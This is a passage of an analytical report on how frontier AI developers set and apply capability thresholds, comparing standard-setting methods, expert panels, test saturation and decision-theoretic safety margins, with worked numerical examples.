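The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives similar reasons for caution in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It says that risk-based thresholds could offer a more direct foundation for decisions once good methods of estimating risk exist. For now, historical data are lacking, some kinds of failure may be unprecedented, and many parties would have to discuss what risk is acceptable. Gekker and colleagues also recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, though they accept risk as one basis for setting them.

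Developers have not said what level of risk is tolerable either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies' published policies, and every company got less than 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Two analysts who worked back from "acceptable" risk could therefore set very different thresholds without either making a mistake.

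Even so, the calculation is a useful check on the experts' estimates. If experts estimating task by task set the threshold at 70, but the calculation gives a threshold between 10 and 50 for every plausible set of figures, the experts are probably picturing a model that is already too dangerous.

### Tests and standards that keep changing

A school test can keep the same cut score for years, but AI tests become outdated much faster. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27 per cent on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. A cut score of 50 per cent set in August would have been out of date within three months, and comparing methods carefully could easily take longer than that.

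When most models score near the top, cut scores of 70 and 90 per cent give the same decisions, and a Bookmark panel has no harder tasks beyond its marker. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for the High level in biology because models may have saturated them. Astra crossed the cut scores on three of the four, including these two. Replacing the tests would mean setting new cut scores, and a comparison of methods on the old questions may not apply to the new ones.

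The standards also change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which defines the company's thresholds, has gone through eight versions since September 2023, and the May 2026 update revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Two panels working from different versions may set different cut scores for that reason alone.

The score of a single model is unstable too. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Jo and Wilson argue that for AI the analyst must add systematic shifts:

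score = true score + shift from wording + shift from settings + shift from context + random error.

Asking more questions reduces random error but does not remove the other shifts. A panel would have to judge the borderline model under stated conditions, and developers would have to test real models under the same conditions.

Resources are one of those conditions. In one of Anthropic's tests, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours and an allowance of one million tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes). An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. A larger allowance might have raised the model's score relative to the line without any change in the model.

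Jo and Wilson also point out that two models with the same percentage of correct answers can get different ability estimates if they miss different questions. An Angoff cut score applies to the total score and a Bookmark cut score to estimated ability, so the two methods could classify a pair of models differently even if both panels had the same borderline model in mind.

### Cases in which two procedures gave different answers

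**Automated tests and expert panels.** Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic used several methods to assess Mythos 5.1 against this threshold.

One automated test involved predicting the properties of biological sequences and designing new ones. Dyno Therapeutics had given it to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in that field. Anthropic set thresholds at the 75th percentile of their scores and at the best score, and Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold on both parts of the test. On another Dyno test, Anthropic set the threshold at the score of a simple existing tool, and the model passed that too.

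The expert panels produced a different result. Specialists worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Reviewers found that the model offered few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach the CB-2 threshold.

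This is consistent with Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic treats the automated results as necessary but not sufficient. A model that failed those tests would be unlikely to replace a top specialist. Once a model passes them, the verdict depends on the panels, which are small. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with the verdict but notes that it may rest on fewer than ten experts, including only three for chemistry. Two of those three considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. If the first two ratings were 3s, the median is 3 and the mean is 2, so the panel's score also depends on how the ratings are combined.

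Anthropic also ran an exercise that resembles the contrasting-groups method. Two teams with specialists in plant disease and three with general microbiologists used the model to plan a defence against an imagined crop disease. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. This is closer to what we would expect if the model could replace specialists. It is weak evidence, though, because there were only five teams and none worked without the model.

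The judgement has become harder with recent models. Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than before. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the next model's system card, agrees that the new model does not reach CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, nobody can compare the panels' implied line with one from another method.

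**Two developers' lines on similar tests.** OpenAI also uses a test from Dyno that involves predicting whether the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble. On OpenAI's version, a simple existing tool scores 0.288, Astra scored 0.528, and OpenAI's line is 0.600. Astra is below that line but would have crossed one set by Anthropic's rule, under which a model crosses the line by beating such a tool. The comparison is rough because OpenAI gives its models 5,000 worked examples, while Anthropic's line is for a version without any. Still, the gap between the lines the two rules would set on OpenAI's version (0.312) is larger than the gap between Astra's score and OpenAI's line (0.072).

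*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with language models had about four times the odds of answering correctly across its tests. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices averaged 27.7 per cent with a model and 5.1 per cent without one. On a long-form virology test, they scored 53.4 per cent with a model and 58.2 per cent without one, which was not a significant difference. Someone who used only one of these two tests would report either a large effect on novices' ability in virology or none, depending on the test.

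*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind, which tested whether language models help novices in a physical laboratory. Novices with access to the models needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells. But the study concludes that strong scores on written tests may overestimate how much models help with laboratory work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn things from watching a procedure that they can't learn from text.

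This trial is the closest published counterpart to a second method for OpenAI's High level. That level concerns help to novices, but OpenAI assesses it with written tests. The trial suggests that these tests can indicate danger too early, but it does not show that they did so for Astra, because it used models from mid-2025 and its participants might have gained more with better training in using the models.

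One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which it checks by asking whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it saw no such doubling. In November, according to Mowshowitz, the AI testing organisation METR estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and potentially up to 3 times. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that its newest model had not reached the threshold.

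METR's central estimate is just below 2, which on a literal reading supports Anthropic, but the upper end of its range is well above 2. Anthropic removed many of its own measurements from the public version of its risk report because it considered them too sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell whether any remaining disagreement comes from the data or from different definitions of a sustained doubling.

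## Deciding with an AI threshold that only one method has set

When an AI developer has used only one method to set a capability threshold, research on tests for people suggests how far to rely on that method, but it cannot show where a second method would have put the threshold.

### What one panel's agreement shows

In an invented example, 12 experts set a line at 60 per cent on a test of dangerous knowledge. Their answers have a standard deviation of 4 points, so the standard error of their average is 1.2 points. A model that scores 52 per cent is almost seven standard errors below the line, which looks like a comfortable margin.

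But the standard error only describes how much the average would change with other experts who answered independently by the same method. It doesn't measure how much the threshold would change with another method, because all 12 experts used the same one. It may also understate how much a second panel's result would differ, as the 16.5-point gap between the Malaysian dental panels showed.

The developer cannot take the missing figure from education either. The three methods that agreed on the National Board of Medical Examiners' test gave cut scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Including the fourth method raises it to 9.7, and on the Kansas reading test it was 14. Jaeger's median ratio of 1.5 between the highest and lowest cut scores doesn't help, because the developer doesn't know where its own threshold falls between them. If 60 were the highest cut score that any method would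 give, the lowest would be 40. If 60 were the lowest, the highest would be 90.

The closest AI figure is the standard deviation of the three possible thresholds on the virology troubleshooting test, which is 8.7 points. But this is only one test, and different rules for setting the thresholds would have given a different spread.

So the developer has to assume how much the threshold would vary between methods and check whether its decision depends on that assumption. Assuming no variation would be hard to justify, since competently run methods have often produced different cut scores on tests for people.

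### A worked example

Suppose the thresholds from all reasonable methods would average 60 and roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. The model's score of 52 is one standard deviation below the average, so about 16 per cent of the methods would have put the threshold at or below 52, and the model would have reached the threshold under those methods.

In practice, the developer knows only that one method gave 60. If that method is a random draw from the spread and the developer has no other information, there is a 16 per cent chance that the average of all the methods is 52 or lower. The chance that one further method would give 52 or lower is higher, about 24 per cent, because that method's result would also vary around the average. The 16 per cent figure is the relevant one for a developer that wants its line to hold for any reasonable method, which is how Linn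 treats the spread.

The developer can now either wait or add the extra safeguards. Waiting when the model is dangerous is a missed danger, and adding the safeguards when it is not dangerous is a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed danger has a loss of 9. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.16 × 9, or about 1.4, while adding the safeguards has an expected loss of 0.84. The developer should therefore add them, even though the model is 8 points below the panel's line.

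With these costs, acting is the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10 per cent. In general, if a missed danger is *k* times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act from a score of

action line = c − zσ,

where c is the panel's line, σ is the standard deviation between methods and z is the value that a standard bell curve stays below with probability k/(k + 1). For *k* = 9, z is 1.282, and the action line is 60 − 1.282 × 8, or about 49.7 per cent.

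If scores rise by four points a month, the gap between 52 and 60 gives two months of warning. Scores reach the action line about 2.6 months before the panel's line. If the safeguards take three months to build, work on them has to start 12 points below the action line, at about 38. Real scores can rise much faster. OpenAI's models gained about 16 points a month on the hacking challenges that Axios reported, and at that pace the 8-point gap would give two weeks of warning.

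The result depends heavily on the assumed spread:

| Standard deviation between methods | Share of methods with a line at or below 52% | Action line | Months before the panel's line | Decision at 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2% | 54.9% | 1.3 | Wait |
| 6 points | 9% | 52.3% | 1.9 | Wait |
| 8 points | 16% | 49.7% | 2.6 | Act |
| 12 points | 25% | 44.6% | 3.8 | Act |
| 16 points | 31% | 39.5% | 5.1 | Act |

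The decision changes at a spread of about 6.2 points, so the developer needs to know only whether the true spread is probably above or below that. There is a similar cutoff for how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. With a spread of 8 points, the developer should act at 52 if it thinks a missed danger is more than 5.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

The formula is less trustworthy for very high cost ratios. A ratio of 99 gives an action line of 41.4, but that number depends on the far end of a bell curve, which nobody has checked. The spread of 8 points is also uncertain. If the developer had estimated it from only four methods, allowing for this uncertainty would lower the action line for a ratio of nine from 49.7 to 46.9.

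### Safety margins

The difference between 60 and 49.7 is a safety margin. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act, agree to use such a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment and people getting around the safeguards, and developers must report the details to the EU's AI Office. The code does not fix the size of the margin. Its examples of uncertainty do not include the choice of standard-setting method, though a gap between methods is a weakness in the assessment.

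Independent random errors combine through their squares, so a smaller error adds little to a larger one. If the model's score has a standard error of 4 points, the combined standard deviation is √(8² + 4²), or 8.9, and the action line drops only from 49.7 to 48.5. An error in a known direction shifts the score by its full amount. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a hypothetical sample passage in which users raise a model's performance to 1.3 times its original level within three or four months of release. The same gain would take the invented model from 52 to about 68, past the panel's line, without any new training, and the developer would then have to compare 68 with the action line.

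Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, developers should also forecast when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier they have already reached. The forecast matters because a margin in points is useful only if developers can build the safeguards before their models' scores cross it.

If the panel's line was right, adding a margin makes the developer restrict its model 2.6 months too early. The developer also chooses σ and *k*, so one that wanted to release the model at 52 could assume a spread of 6 points. It should therefore publish both numbers before it tests the model.

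### Two lines with an undecided zone

*STREAM* describes two scores that a developer could use instead of a single threshold. A result below the "rule-out" score gives high confidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and one above the "rule-in" score gives high confidence that the model has it. A test may support only one of these scores. In one of *STREAM*'s invented examples, novices score 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Because the test is easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60 almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, but a score above 60 is only minor evidence of that skill and calls for more testing.

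If the developer in the worked example accepts a 10 per cent chance of error at each end, its rule-out score is 49.7 and its rule-in score is 70.3. The model that scored 52 is in the undecided zone between them, which takes about five months to cross if scores rise four points a month.

A wide zone doesn't necessarily reflect how much the result depends on the method. In another of *STREAM*'s examples, eight biosecurity experts answer in three rounds and reach a consensus that scores of 45 to 65 per cent are moderately concerning and higher scores are highly concerning. One panel set both ends of this 20-point zone by one procedure, so a different method might move both.

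*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement, with a "yellow line" as an early warning before the "red line". Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing. Google already uses a warning line for cyberattacks, and Tech Policy Press's *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* quotes the company's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed it.

The developer still has to decide what to do with a model in the zone. A developer that adds safeguards there is using the lower line as its threshold, and one that carries on as before is using the upper line. The zone makes a difference only if the developer gets better evidence while the model is still in it.

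Anthropic's experience with biological risk suggests that testing may not settle whether the risk from a model is high or low. In a post announcing version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

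In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the policy's redesign adds that the company turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025 and still lacked compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months later. Scores on the invented test would have risen by 36 points in that time.

### A second method only near the line

Running a second method for every threshold would be expensive, and for many models it would not change the decision. Suppose different people run a second method, and its error is independent of the first method's and also has a standard deviation of 8 points. Averaging the two results cuts the margin from 10.3 to about 7.2 points. If the second method also gives 60, the action line rises to 52.8, and the developer, whose model scores 52, can wait, but only for about six days. If it gives 70, the average is 65, the action line is 57.8, and the developer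 can wait about six weeks.

For a model that scores below about 42 or above about 64, the second result has less than a 3 per cent chance of changing the decision. The developer should therefore start the second method when its models reach the low 40s. If it waits until they score 52, it will have to add the safeguards while the second panel works. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy for developers whose models are behind the most advanced, saves effort in a similar way by starting with cheap preliminary tests and setting "pre-hazard" thresholds ahead of those for hazardous capabilities.

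This approach is easy to abuse if the developer picks the second method after seeing the model's score. If a developer ran two methods and kept the higher threshold, that threshold would average 4.5 points above the mean of all reasonable methods. With three methods, the difference would be 6.8 points, or about seven weeks. The developer should name the second method and the rule for combining the results before either panel meets.

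### No fixed score

A developer can also weigh all the evidence without setting a cut score. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, the one for automated AI research, was quantitative, and that the company did not say how it would measure that threshold.

Such a judgement can use evidence that no test score contains, including forecasts. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November 2026. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says the model has not met the threshold for AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". A securities filing says the company has met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about the company. The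 filing's use of forecasts gives Anthropic a margin measured in time instead of test points.

Developers can also pause releases without relying on a test score. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development. That is a judgement about the company's readiness, which a capability test would not measure.

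The weakness is that outsiders have little to check. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed partly because of its own tests of the model, which most outside readers could not have run.

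In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined reports on three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that none stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. As a compromise, they suggest that developers publish in advance which results would change their conclusions, without having to treat these as binding.

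*STREAM* gives an example of a rule that a developer might publish, which moves a model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include scores above the experts' average on two tests, a large benefit to novices in a trial and a majority vote of an expert panel. The rule combines several procedures, so no single method decides the outcome. But requiring a majority of the conditions treats missing a danger as about as bad as raising a false alarm. A developer that considered a missed danger nine times as bad would probably require only one or two conditions.

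### The case for one fixed line

Gekker and colleagues advise settling disagreements at the design stage. This has practical value because the developer commits to a fixed threshold before it knows which product the threshold will delay. By the time of the evaluation, the developer may have a finished model and customers waiting for it, and can use any uncertainty in the method to argue for release.

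It is also easy to check. Anyone who can run the test can compare 52 with 60, but to check a margin, they must also judge the assumed spread and costs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that thresholds should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict.

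A fixed threshold leaves a developer less room to choose a convenient method later, which is what the board in Kleinke's licensing case did. A developer whose model scored 62 would have an obvious reason to prefer a method that set the threshold at 65. Written standards can change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research and a revised one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the new wording for research but objects that the biological weapons threshold now covers only models that substitute for scarce human experts, not those that help in other ways. If the old standard had included a score, outsiders could at least test new models against it.

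But a developer with a fixed threshold still has discretion over how it measures the model. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's earlier policy would have required the company to pause or slow down alone if a model crossed either of two high thresholds. The author felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls. The pressure would probably be weaker if the first consequence of crossing a threshold were modest and someone outside the company ran the test.

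These arguments are reasons to fix a line in advance, but not to choose 60 over 49.7. A developer that chooses 60 assumes either that other methods would agree or that a missed danger is no worse than a false alarm. It could instead fix the line at 49.7 and publish the panel's result, the assumed spread, how much worse it considers a missed danger than a false alarm, and the rule for using a second method. Under that rule, the developer could raise the line to 57.8 if the second method later gave 70, but would have to lower it to 47.8 if that method gave 50.
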